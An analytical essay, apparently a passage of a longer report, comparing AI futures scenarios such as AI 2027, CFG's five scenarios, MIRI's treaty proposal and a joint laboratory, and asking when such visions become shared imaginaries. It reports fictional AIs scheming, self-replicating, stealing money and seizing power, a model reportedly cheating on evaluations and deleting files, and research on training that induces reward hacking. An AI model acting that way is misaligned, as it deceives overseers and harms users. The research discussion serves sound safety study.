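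He says, for example, that each new model appears without any account of how engineers could build it, and that terms such as "neuralese recurrence" belong with the "positronic brain" of *Star Trek*. He adds that the story moves from technical matters to politics when it runs short of technical detail, so readers hear about Agent-3 through a briefing for the President, and that the language starts out neutral and becomes emotional and anthropomorphic.

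Some of this criticism is unfair. AI 2027 explains neuralese in a long box. A model that reasons in words passes only about 17 bits to its next step with each word or word fragment. Its internal state contains thousands of numbers, so passing that state along directly would lose much less. The scenario cites a 2024 paper in which Meta researchers tried this, and it explains why companies had not yet adopted the method. None of this proves that the method would be ready by March 2027, but neuralese is a research proposal rather than a plot device. The President's briefing comes in May, after two chapters that deal mostly with how Agent-3 works and how OpenBrain tests it.

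Marcus's criticism is better supported in the case of Agent-4. The scenario attributes it to "substantial algorithmic strides" without explaining what they are. He is also partly right about the language. The narrator calls Agent-5 "so darn lovable and wise", but the change is smaller than Marcus suggests, because the narrator already calls Agent-1 a "scatterbrained employee" in 2026. The narrator's first description of what Agent-4 likes also begins with a warning about anthropomorphising.

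### A fiction that people don't recognise as one

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that fiction and science mix constantly, whereas Marcus treats them as opposites. The paper defines "sociotechnical fictions" as imagined things that circulate inside science and technology as metaphors, scenarios, prototypes and technical documents. People don't recognise them as fiction because they carry scientific authority. They are easier to produce than facts, and they make a technology that doesn't exist yet feel close enough to invest in, regulate or fear.

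The paper uses AGI as its main example of "deep hype". Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but deep hype can last for decades because its promises are enormous and have no firm date, so nobody can show that they have failed. Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that keep it going, including what AGI means, when it will arrive, how it would make money and whether it would kill everyone. Fear holds attention as well as hope does, so a warning can also partly serve as an advertisement. Marcus similarly complains that *AI 2027* is practically marketing material for the companies its writers want to slow down.

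The scenario fits part of this description. Its graphs, footnotes and research supplements lend authority to scenes that research could not establish, such as what a Chinese AI would offer an American one in July 2028. But its writers say openly that much of it is guesswork. They also give a month for nearly every event, so readers can check whether the predictions come true, which is the opposite of what deep hype requires.

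Belsunces Gonçalves also writes that AGI functions as a sociotechnical fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". The analysis doesn't need this premise and is better without it. The same paper calls the feasibility of AGI a matter of "strong controversy" and says that sociotechnical fictions help technologies come into being, which they could hardly do if only impossible things counted. Investors can also be carried away by stories about a feasible technology, as they were with railways in the 1840s.

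The premise has also become less plausible. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) wrote that every existing AI system was undoubtedly built for a specific domain, and suggested that people kept talking about AGI partly because of business motives and partly because of characters like HAL. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of about 2,500 expert-level questions from many academic fields, was published in January 2025, when the best models scored below 10 percent. AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reports 2026 scores of 45.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 46.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, and both companies have released stronger models since. OpenAI also described how GPT-5.6 was speeding up research inside the company, which is the first step in Good's argument.

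A model that answers examination questions in dozens of subjects and helps to build its successor isn't narrow in any ordinary sense. Whether it counts as AGI depends on the definition, but anyone who declares AGI infeasible now needs an argument, and Belsunces Gonçalves mostly cites other sceptics. The same newsletter reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had assessed, and that some users said the model had deleted their files without permission. An OpenAI employee replied that such incidents were very rare and came from unsafe configurations. These real cases of AI misbehaving are much less cinematic than Agent-4.

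### Why detail persuades

Marcus mentions in passing Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's Linda problem. They described Linda as a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent of respondents chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

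The same article, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), reports the experiment most relevant to scenarios. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations, also in 1983. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The analysts thus judged the more demanding event more than three times as likely.

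The invasion of Poland gave analysts a reason for the break in relations. Those who weren't given one had to think of their own reasons, and most probably thought of few. Adding a believable cause makes an outcome easier to picture, and people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it. Each analyst in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. This makes the result more relevant here, because readers of *AI 2027* also see only the detailed version. The claim that AI will destroy humanity by 2030 sounds far-fetched by itself, but a story in which a company hides its best model, spies steal it, both governments panic and a committee ignores a warning sounds like the news. By the time the biological weapons appear, the reader has accepted many smaller steps.

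But each added step makes the whole scenario less likely. Even ten steps at 80 percent each have only about an 11 percent chance of all happening. Marcus makes the same point with lower probabilities. He supposes that the scenario needs eight independent things to happen, each with a 5 percent chance, which gives 0.05^8, or one in 25.6 billion. The table shows how much this result depends on the probability he chose.

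| Chance of each step | Five steps | Eight steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 66% | 60% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 25.6 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |

Marcus calls his 5 percent generous but doesn't defend it for any particular step. The steps aren't independent either, because AI that automates coding is much more likely to automate the rest of AI research. He also mixes up the two endings when he describes people replaced by domesticated creatures in a "bloodless coup". The creatures appear in the race ending, and the coup takes place in China in the slowdown ending.

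A more serious problem is that a story and its outcome have different probabilities. Suppose the race ending has ten steps: AI automates coding, China steals a model, AI automates AI research, its reasoning becomes unreadable, it turns out to be misaligned, researchers find evidence of this, an insider leaks it, a committee takes charge, the company keeps using the model, and the AIs defeat the humans. If each step has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the full sequence has an 11 percent chance. But the disaster requires only five of them: the automation of coding and of research, the misalignment, the continued use and the defeat. If each of those stays at 80 percent regardless of the other steps, the chance of disaster is 33 percent. The theft and the leak make the story better and its exact course less likely, but they have little effect on whether it ends badly. The 80 percent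 figures are only illustrative, and someone who puts the misalignment step at 10 percent will get a much lower total.

Readers can therefore overestimate the probability of an outcome because the story is vivid, as the analysts in Istanbul did. They can also dismiss an outcome because the particular story is improbable, even though the outcome could happen in many other ways.

### In defence of telling it as a story

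The best defense of AI 2027 against Marcus is that its detail makes mistakes easier to find. Because the scenario gives dates, Marcus can object that Agent-3 arrives only three months after Agent-2. In a footnote, AI 2027 predicted that by mid-2025 coding agents would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs. In August 2025 OpenAI reported 74.9 percent for its new model, GPT-5. A forecast of "rapid progress in coding" would have been too vague to test against that result.

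This defence covers less of the text than it seems to. The benchmark scores can be checked, but they are mostly in the notes. The memorable scenes, such as the tense meetings and the troubled President, either can't be checked or would count as correct if something roughly similar happened.

The writers also reply that they offer one path among many. They explored other branches while writing and say they are "not particularly attached" to this one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) partly support this approach in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, which advises officials to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as exact estimates. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and would be hard to improvise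 for. The report isn't wholly independent, since its acknowledgements list Kokotajlo among those who gave feedback. The advice also assumes that planners have several scenarios in front of them. Most readers of *AI 2027* have one, with two endings, and a single vivid story is more likely to narrow their view of what could happen than to broaden it.

Resemblance to science fiction is not evidence for or against a prediction. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in *The World Set Free* (1914). The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, and the next year he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction that made real ones possible. Wells got the details wrong, as his bombs went on exploding for weeks, but he was right that atomic energy could be used in a weapon. *AI 2027* correctly notes in a footnote that the last decade is full of things that sounded like science fiction and became real,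 but it leaves out those that haven't. Flying cars are one example, and the scenario itself jokes that the investor Peter Thiel "finally gets his flying car" in 2029.

### When the machines read the stories

Stories about AI might change how AI behaves, because language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, including decades of fiction about machines that turn on their makers. *AI 2027* raises this possibility. According to the scenario, a model that has just finished this early training, called pretraining, can imitate any kind of author. When somebody tells it that it is an AI, it draws on what it has read about AIs, which may explain why science-fiction "tropes" turn up in real systems.

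Researchers have begun to test this. For *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two sets of artificial documents about the company's model, Claude. One set described Claude as often cheating to get better scores, and the other described it as never doing so. The documents discussed cheating but contained no examples to copy, yet models trained on them shifted towards the behaviour described. Further ordinary training removed the worst behaviour but left subtler effects.

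Hu and colleagues started from a model already trained on most of the internet. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues controlled the training data from the beginning. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on different amounts of writing about AI. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI led to a notable increase in misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45 percent to 9 percent. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened both effects but did not remove them. The researchers call these effects "self-fulfilling" alignment and misalignment, and recommend that developers consider alignment when they choose pretraining data as well as afterwards.

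These are controlled experiments, so they are much better evidence than an anecdote about a chatbot that talks like HAL, but they don't show that novels are to blame. The researchers added artificial documents in bulk, whereas a single scenario, even one as widely discussed as *AI 2027*, is a tiny part of a large model's training data. The experiments also don't show that a small model's test score predicts whether a far more capable system would plot against the people running it.

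Stories play a minor part in the scenario's theory of misalignment. The pretrained model is harmless and becomes misaligned through later training that rewards success more reliably than honesty. If that is right, a model trained on no science fiction could still end up like Agent-4. The writers are also doubtful about censoring training data. By April 2027, OpenBrain has removed every specific mention of "honeypots", staged temptations that test whether an AI will misbehave, from Agent-3's training data. Agent-3 is smart enough to guess that they exist anyway, perhaps partly because the mentions are missing. Adding stories about trustworthy machines, as Tice and colleagues did, would leave no such gap to notice.

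## What other AI futures have been written?

Both endings of *AI 2027* assume that AI soon takes over AI research, that only the United States and China could lead, that superintelligence arrives whichever way the committee votes, and that new technology transforms the economy within a year or two. Other writers have changed each of these assumptions, but few wrote stories. Some drafted a treaty, a research agenda or a plan for a shared laboratory, and their futures lack the dates and characters that make *AI 2027* easy to argue with.

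### Five scenarios with two endings each

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, covers an unusually wide range of futures in five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ on whether AI automates AI research or progress levels off, and on whether one actor dominates or several compete.

"Plateau" drops the assumption that AI keeps improving quickly. AI companies run short of good training data and then of money. In one ending, FrontierAI, the fictional market leader, makes modest gains from a last huge training run. AI shares crash, and by 2029 people treat AI as an ordinary tool. In the other ending, the run succeeds and a rival gives away a similar model. That model's safeguards soon fail, and hackers use it to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments.

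"Big AI" describes a future with AI progress but no takeover. AI agents work like interns who need supervision, and five American companies control most of them. Either European and open-source rivals give customers a real choice, or the companies suspend their services in Europe when the EU refuses to weaken its rules.

In *AI 2027*, the leak about Agent-4 leads to a vote in one committee. An accident has a much larger effect in "Diplomacy", where a widely used model called Nova copies itself to rented servers. It collects about $140,000, mainly through phishing and cryptocurrency theft, before FrontierAI and the US military shut the copies down. The damage is small, but governments respond by cooperating. In one ending, they sign a treaty that licenses AI companies, taxes them at 25 percent and shares the money among member countries. In the other, a Chinese-American agreement to hold back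 new models gives way to competition.

The remaining two stories are closest to *AI 2027*. In "Arms race", secret state projects and a crisis over Taiwan lead to either a war or a nuclear standoff followed by an uneasy truce. In "Take-off", self-improving AIs either run a prosperous world on people's behalf or only pretend to until 2032, when they assassinate dozens of leaders and take control.

### Europe as an inspector

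Europe does far more in these stories than in *AI 2027*, where its leaders hold summits to no effect. In one ending of "Big AI", a European company called NimbusAI trains a competitive model and sells it to governments and privacy-conscious customers. In "Diplomacy", the European Commission sets aside 35 percent of the capacity of its new "gigafactories" (very large computing centres) for safety research.

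During the truce in "Arms race", the European Union and several neutral countries send auditors to data centres and chip factories, because neither the United States nor China trusts the other to report honestly. The EU then argues that it can't monitor systems it doesn't understand, and wins permission to build its own advanced AI while the two superpowers jointly oversee its supply chains. The world ends up with three blocs, because each superpower finds Europe less threatening than it finds the other superpower.

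CFG doesn't always flatter Europe. In "Take-off", European leaders give up on a home-grown champion and focus on adopting other people's models. NimbusAI's success depends on a gigafactory nearing completion in 2027. In November 2026, Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* reported that the Commission's president still described seven gigafactories as a plan. Countries outside the three blocs play small parts, such as India and Britain trying to mediate between Washington and Beijing.

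### How CFG chose its stories

CFG worked on the scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. The team listed 25 factors that could change AI's course and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. These included whether AI can automate AI research, whether powerful models are free to download, and whether at least 20 countries and regions sign a binding safety agreement. The team treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 possible worlds. It then discarded worlds that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers, and grouped the rest. Foresight researchers call this approach morphological analysis.

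Twenty experts commented on the drafts. CFG excluded people who worked directly for industry, but the group included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, so the scenarios aren't fully independent of *AI 2027*. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but added the three-bloc ending after commenters suggested a long standoff instead.

CFG left out of its published scenarios worlds in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because worlds with misuse are more useful to policymakers. Readers who judged the danger of open models by how often they cause trouble in these scenarios would therefore overestimate it. CFG also rejected an arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic. This exclusion is doubtful, since governments may race because they expect a breakthrough, well before anyone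 achieves one.

The method also reduced the public's role. One of the 25 factors was a backlash in which more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to shut down AI progress. CFG removed it from the core list because a backlash would work through other factors, such as a safety agreement. This avoids counting the same cause twice, but as a result the team built its worlds around what companies and governments do. Public anger still appears in the stories, and millions of people in "Diplomacy" decide to live with as little AI as possible.

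CFG considered attaching probabilities to the scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to prepare for all of them. Readers therefore can't call any single scenario a failed forecast, but they can still ask how well each one matches events so far.

### The plateau that didn't come

"Plateau" is doing badly as a forecast. It correctly predicted that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026. In July, Astral Codex Ten described their "rise and quick takeover" as having happened early in the year. But in the story, a shortage of data and money has nearly halted progress by late 2026, and the idea of an AI arms race has largely faded.

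AI funding continued. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that by late October five American companies had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, mostly on data centres, equipment, energy and leases. Models also kept improving. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a test whose puzzles humans could all solve, and the best models scored below 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard version, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The idea of an AI race also persisted in Washington.

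The story's explanation was wrong, as were its dates. In "Plateau", the largest public models of mid-2026 are trained with well over 10^27 computing operations, and adding more computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements. Companies try to make models learn more from the same data, but none succeed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a nearly opposite account. He wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It was reasonable to doubt whether companies could keep improving AI by making training runs larger, but "Plateau" underestimated how much they could improve it in other ways.

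"Take-off" did better. In it, a new generation of agents makes a major leap in software engineering in February 2026. CFG wrote it at the same time and with the same information, which is a good argument for publishing several scenarios instead of one.

*Preparing for the Age of AI*, from the German appliedAI Institute, weighs three projections of AI progress over the next 36 months. The institute revises it to keep it current, most recently in August 2026. AI does part of the news monitoring, and human experts review the results. The updates make it more useful to a planner than a story from 2025, but critics will find it harder to hold a forecaster to a text that keeps changing.

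### Transformation at the speed of institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, change a different assumption. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations adapt, which they expect to be slow. They published the essay in November to announce a nonprofit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL).

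Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI on two axes, one for how seriously people take its power to transform society and the other for how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. Many AI chief executives, they write, take the power seriously and ignore the obstacles. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think slowing AI progress is the main way to keep people safe. People on the other side treat existing professions and rules as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both the power and the obstacles seriously.

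Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon, while sceptics reply that new drugs will still have to go through years of clinical trials. They agree with the sceptics that trials are an obstacle, but ask what could shorten them, such as testing drugs partly by computer simulation or redesigning the regulators. They want institutions to survive the transition but change a great deal.

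They are a little unfair to the chief executives, because the essay they link to as an example of the enthusiasts' view, Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, does discuss what could slow AI's effects. They are right that others share their position. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute 12 days after *AI 2027*, set out an early version of it and classed AI with electricity and the internet. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026) reports a survey of hundreds of technology experts. Of these, 82 percent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years, and the experts called for an "institutions-first" programme to help society cope.

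Institutions adapt slowly, which is a good reason to doubt the economic parts of *AI 2027*, such as factories producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. That slowness matters less to the scenario's most frightening part, in which Agent-4 becomes dangerous inside OpenBrain before any hospital, court or school has had to adapt to it.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI can do AI research by itself. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results a computer can check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks, where it has not. They had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. This is good evidence about the agents they tested but much weaker evidence about the agents of 2028, and the group plans to repeat the test as models improve.

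### A treaty to stop

Superintelligence eventually arrives in both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIRI, proposes that governments postpone it until they can deal with the risks, which could take decades. The paper includes a full draft treaty.

The treaty would ban any new training run that uses more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025). Intelligence agencies would look for hidden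 chips by following supply chains, watching electricity use and encouraging whistleblowers.

A limit on computing power would not be enough by itself. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would improve a hundredfold in about two and a half years, and a run at the 10^24 limit would then match one that takes 10^26 operations now. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Governments would probably find this the hardest part to enforce, because research on algorithms is easier to hide than a data centre.

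Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty, the world would give up useful AI and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might expose secrets, and the treaty would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more. They admit that the political will doesn't exist yet. They estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

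The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose changes the outcome of *AI 2027* but not who is in charge. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs it, and other countries could join if they had enough power or influence over AI. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to sign, and would consider sanctions against those that refuse.

### A laboratory to share

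Another way to end the race is to allow only one developer. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world that could develop advanced AI. Its member governments would ban everyone else from doing so and would share the benefits. The three writers left aside whether governments would agree to this.

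*AI 2040*'s lead author, Larsen, calls a similar idea "CERN for AI" and thinks it might compete with his own plan. He describes an international project that builds frontier AI while regulators keep all other projects well behind it. CFG uses the same nickname for a more modest idea, an EU body that runs safety research.

Scher and colleagues reject every plan that continues towards superintelligence now, on the grounds that nobody knows how to align it, "including regulators or an international standards body". This objection is strong against a joint laboratory that hurries but weaker against one willing to wait, since a laboratory without rivals can stop without falling behind. Power may be a greater difficulty, because a joint laboratory would control technology that nobody else had, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Its members would therefore have to settle how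 many votes each country gets before it built anything.

### Three doctrines, and some views that don't fit

Amadori and colleagues sorted experts' predictions about AI into three doctrines: dominance, extinction and replacement. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many or even nearly all human tasks, but countries and economies survive in recognisable form.

They concede that many experts hedge between doctrines, which makes Amodei hard to classify. They cite *Machines of Loving Grace* for the dominance doctrine, because he hopes that democracies can turn their lead into a lasting advantage, and later cite the same essay for the replacement doctrine. The replacement category is also broad enough to include both Marc Andreessen, who thinks technology never destroys jobs overall, and Gary Marcus, who fears that AI will flood democracies with persuasive lies.

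The four writers listed affiliations with ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and Conjecture, an AI company whose leaders also worry about it. Miotti had also co-written the proposal for a consortium. These ties may help explain why they distinguish so carefully among the catastrophic views but group most of the others together.

Kapoor and colleagues are closest to the replacement doctrine but don't fit it well. Amadori and colleagues define that doctrine by its expectation of "predictable and limited" development, whereas Kapoor and colleagues take self-improving AI seriously and expect AI to transform society. *AI 2040* fits none of the three doctrines, because superintelligence arrives in it, people keep control, and no country dominates the others.

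Other writers object to the question that all three doctrines answer, which is what happens once companies build human-like or superhuman machines. DAIR does so in its defence of refusal. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argue that the dominant vision treats intelligence as autonomous when it is social, and that it concentrates power in an engineering elite. They would rather fund technology that helps people work together, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a scandal that a 1990s dream of superintelligence still shapes the debate, and they doubt that AGI could free organisations from depending on people.

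### The futures side by side

The table leaves out the three doctrines, which are categories of prediction. It includes the joint laboratory as Hausenloy and colleagues describe it.

| Future | Who decides | Who is the rival | What the public does | Does AGI arrive? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | OpenBrain's leaders and the President | China, then Agent-4 | Protests, and helps bring about one slowdown | Yes, in 2027 | Extinction, or control by a small committee |
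| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The American and Chinese governments | Each other, and any secret project | Makes AI an election issue, then lives on dividends | Yes, by 2035 | People trust AI with lasting power in 2040 |
| CFG, "Plateau" | Companies and investors | Hackers, in one ending | Adopts AI, or protests against it | No | An ordinary tool, or constant cyberattacks |
| CFG, "Big AI" | Five American companies | European regulators and companies | Depends on agents, and protests over jobs | No | A competitive market, or Europe cut off |
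| CFG, "Diplomacy" | Governments, after an accident | Rogue AI, then each other | Demands oversight, and some people refuse AI | Nearly or fully, by the early 2030s | A licensing treaty, or renewed competition |
| CFG, "Arms race" | The American and Chinese leaders | Each other | Protests with little effect | Not clearly, by 2029 | War, or three wary blocs |
| CFG, "Take-off" | Two companies, then AIs | Each other, then AIs | Protests, then withdraws from politics | Yes, around 2028 | Prosperity under AI, or a takeover |
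| Kapoor and colleagues | Many institutions | None | Not specified | Left open | No ending |
| Scher and colleagues | A council led by the United States and China | Secret projects | Supplies whistleblowers | Not until it is safe | A halt, possibly for decades |
| Joint laboratory | Member governments | Any project outside it | Not specified | Yes, in one place | Members share the benefits |

Nobody appears to have written a detailed story in which AGI is possible and a legislature, voters or unions decide what happens to it. In the stories above, the public at most puts pressure on the people who decide. The scenarios unions helped to make are about jobs and pay, not who controls AGI.

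The writers' expertise explains this gap better than low odds do. The *AI 2040* team spent about a year on Plan A even though they thought America was unlikely to follow it. Larsen says his team is especially uncertain about how American government and society would change, partly because these questions are further outside its expertise. Leaving out legislatures is partly a judgment about plausibility in *AI 2027*, where events move quickly, but it looks like neglect in *AI 2040*, which covers ten years.

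The halt and the joint laboratory also lack stories. Larsen lists both among the scenarios he would like someone to write, and in July 2026 he said that nobody had publicly worked through any rival to Plan A in nearly as much depth. The AI Futures Project offers two explanations. It claims that most AI policy proposals fall apart when somebody tries to describe in detail a world where they succeed, which would mean the stories are missing because the plans are implausible. It also points out that writing such a story about your own plan may expose its faults, and writing one about a rival's plan is a lot of work for little reward. The second explanation has more support so far, because the first can't be tested until people write the stories. A story about a halt, for example, would have to show how governments keep a research ban in force through five or six elections.

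Nobody has written a story with specific dates about the future that Kapoor and colleagues describe. "Big AI" comes close, with capable agents and uneven adoption, but AGI never arrives in it. A story about clinical trials getting shorter has no obvious climax, which may be why novelists and forecasters have not written one. It would still be worth writing, because Kapoor and colleagues would have to say which rules change, in which year, and who insists on the change.

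No country other than the United States or China builds AGI first in any of these futures, and this gap probably does reflect implausibility. Even NimbusAI only matches most of what American systems can do, and that takes a new computing centre and a great deal of political support. A writer who put Brazil or Nigeria in the lead would have to explain how the country got the chips.

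## When does a scenario become a shared imaginary?

Under Jasanoff's 2015 definition, a vision is a sociotechnical imaginary only if it is desirable, collectively held, institutionally stabilised and publicly performed. Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, but a large readership alone does not meet these conditions. The table applies each condition to the AI Futures Project's two scenarios and to the broader AGI vision that American AI companies promote. In that vision, machines will soon surpass people, and a society that welcomes them will be far richer.

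| Condition | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040: Plan A* | The companies' AGI vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | Partly: it shows what people could lose but recommends nothing | Yes: it is a recommendation | Yes, to its promoters |
| Collectively held | Widely read, but reading is not agreement | By its writers and some supporters | Within much of the industry, but probably not by the public |
| Institutionally stabilised | No | No government has adopted the treaty | Partly, through investment and a voluntary accord |
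| Publicly performed | Yes, in interviews and podcasts | Yes, in the same ways | Yes, up to a White House ceremony |

### Can a disaster be a desirable future?

*AI 2027* ends in human extinction or in rule by a small committee, and recommends neither. A strict reading of "desirable" in the definition of a sociotechnical imaginary excludes it. But Jasanoff also wrote of visions "of resistance against the undesirable" (quoted by the anthropology blog CASTAC, 2024). By that wording, shared resistance to a future can count as an imaginary.

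Researchers at the University of Vienna study refusals of this kind, which they call "reverse" imaginaries, according to the Harvard STS Program's *Imaginaries Work at Other Institutions*. Their main example is Austria, where a 1978 referendum rejected starting up a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf by 50.5 to 49.5 percent. The plant has never run. The Vienna group finds that Austrians came to see their country as free of nuclear power and genetically modified food, and that this now affects how they judge newer technologies. The closest equivalents for AI are the treaty proposed by MIRI and the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose supporters want a world without superintelligence for now. *AI 2027* isn't a reverse imaginary, because it doesn't propose refusing anything.

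Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society takes a looser approach, in which an artist's dark vision can become part of an imaginary that other people build. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* proposed no policy, yet it became a symbol of technology out of control. Opponents of genetically modified crops took the word "Frankenfoods" from it in the 1990s, more than 170 years after the novel was published. By this standard, *AI 2027* would become part of a shared imaginary once people who had never read it began arguing in its terms. Twenty months after its publication, it is too early to tell whether that will happen.

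Belsunces Gonçalves is more suspicious, calling stories of extinction "wishful worries", or imagined threats that overshadow urgent present ones. On this account, such stories draw attention and money towards AGI, help its promoters consolidate control and strengthen calls for unregulated progress. The last claim doesn't fit *AI 2027* well, since its writers later proposed a treaty that would stop all new training for a time. *The Stories We Govern By* argues more plausibly that stories about existential risk favour government by experts and leave out wider democratic debate. *AI 2027* does put a handful of insiders in charge. But fear of AI doesn't have to lead to government by experts. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, for example, would make superintelligence depend on public consent.

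A warning also shows what its writers want to protect, and in *AI 2027* that is human control as well as survival. In the race ending, people live comfortably almost until the end, but the scenario presents this as a catastrophe in progress because they have lost the power to decide anything. It gives little detail about what people would do with control if they kept it. *AI 2040* adds some, including dividends, open research and the option of an indefinite pause.

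### Who wants superintelligence?

American polls suggest that the public does not share the companies' hopes. In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, reported that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute has a stake in the result, and it is easy for respondents to agree to a condition like "until it is proven safe."

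Another survey asked about a ban more directly and got a similar result. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis et al., 2025) reports that 63 percent of Americans in 2023 supported banning smarter-than-human AI. The survey covered 3,500 people across two rounds, in 2021 and 2023. The median respondent in 2023 expected sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings, within five years. Sentience and superintelligence are different, but the answers show that people can expect a technology soon without wanting it.

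The Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on the issue, asked about AI in general. Its April 2025 report compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts, all interviewed in 2024. Fifty-six percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Later that year, Pew reported that in a typical country among the 25 it surveyed, 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 16 percent were more excited than concerned.

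The Imagining the Digital Future Center's 2026 survey measured what technology experts expect, so it is weak evidence of what the public wants. The public polls all predate the events of autumn 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

A defender of the AGI vision could reply that the relevant collective is the AI industry. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society accepts that companies and professions can have their own imaginaries. But a collective defined as the people who already believe in a vision will always pass the test. Researchers need a group that they can identify without asking what its members believe, such as American adults or the experts in Pew's sample. Even among those experts, only a little over half were optimistic.

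Matthew Paskins's review for BSLS suggests another way to look for agreement, in the assumptions that opponents share. He notes that for Charles Taylor, some imaginaries change what anyone in a society can imagine, including people who dislike the change. He also notes that opponents in some of the controversies in Jasanoff and Kim's book shared assumptions about what science was for. Similarly, the companies that want to build superintelligence and the campaigners who want to ban it both assume that somebody could build it fairly soon. That expectation is probably the most widely shared part of the vision, and people can hold it without agreeing on whether the result would be good.

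### "It's not artificial, it's super"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order's terms make it weaker evidence than it first appears that the vision has entered the institutions of government.

The order sets no deadline for agencies to switch terms and lets existing documents keep their titles, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of AI. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, likewise tells compliance managers that the legal definitions have not changed for now. The President's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a law with a new definition.

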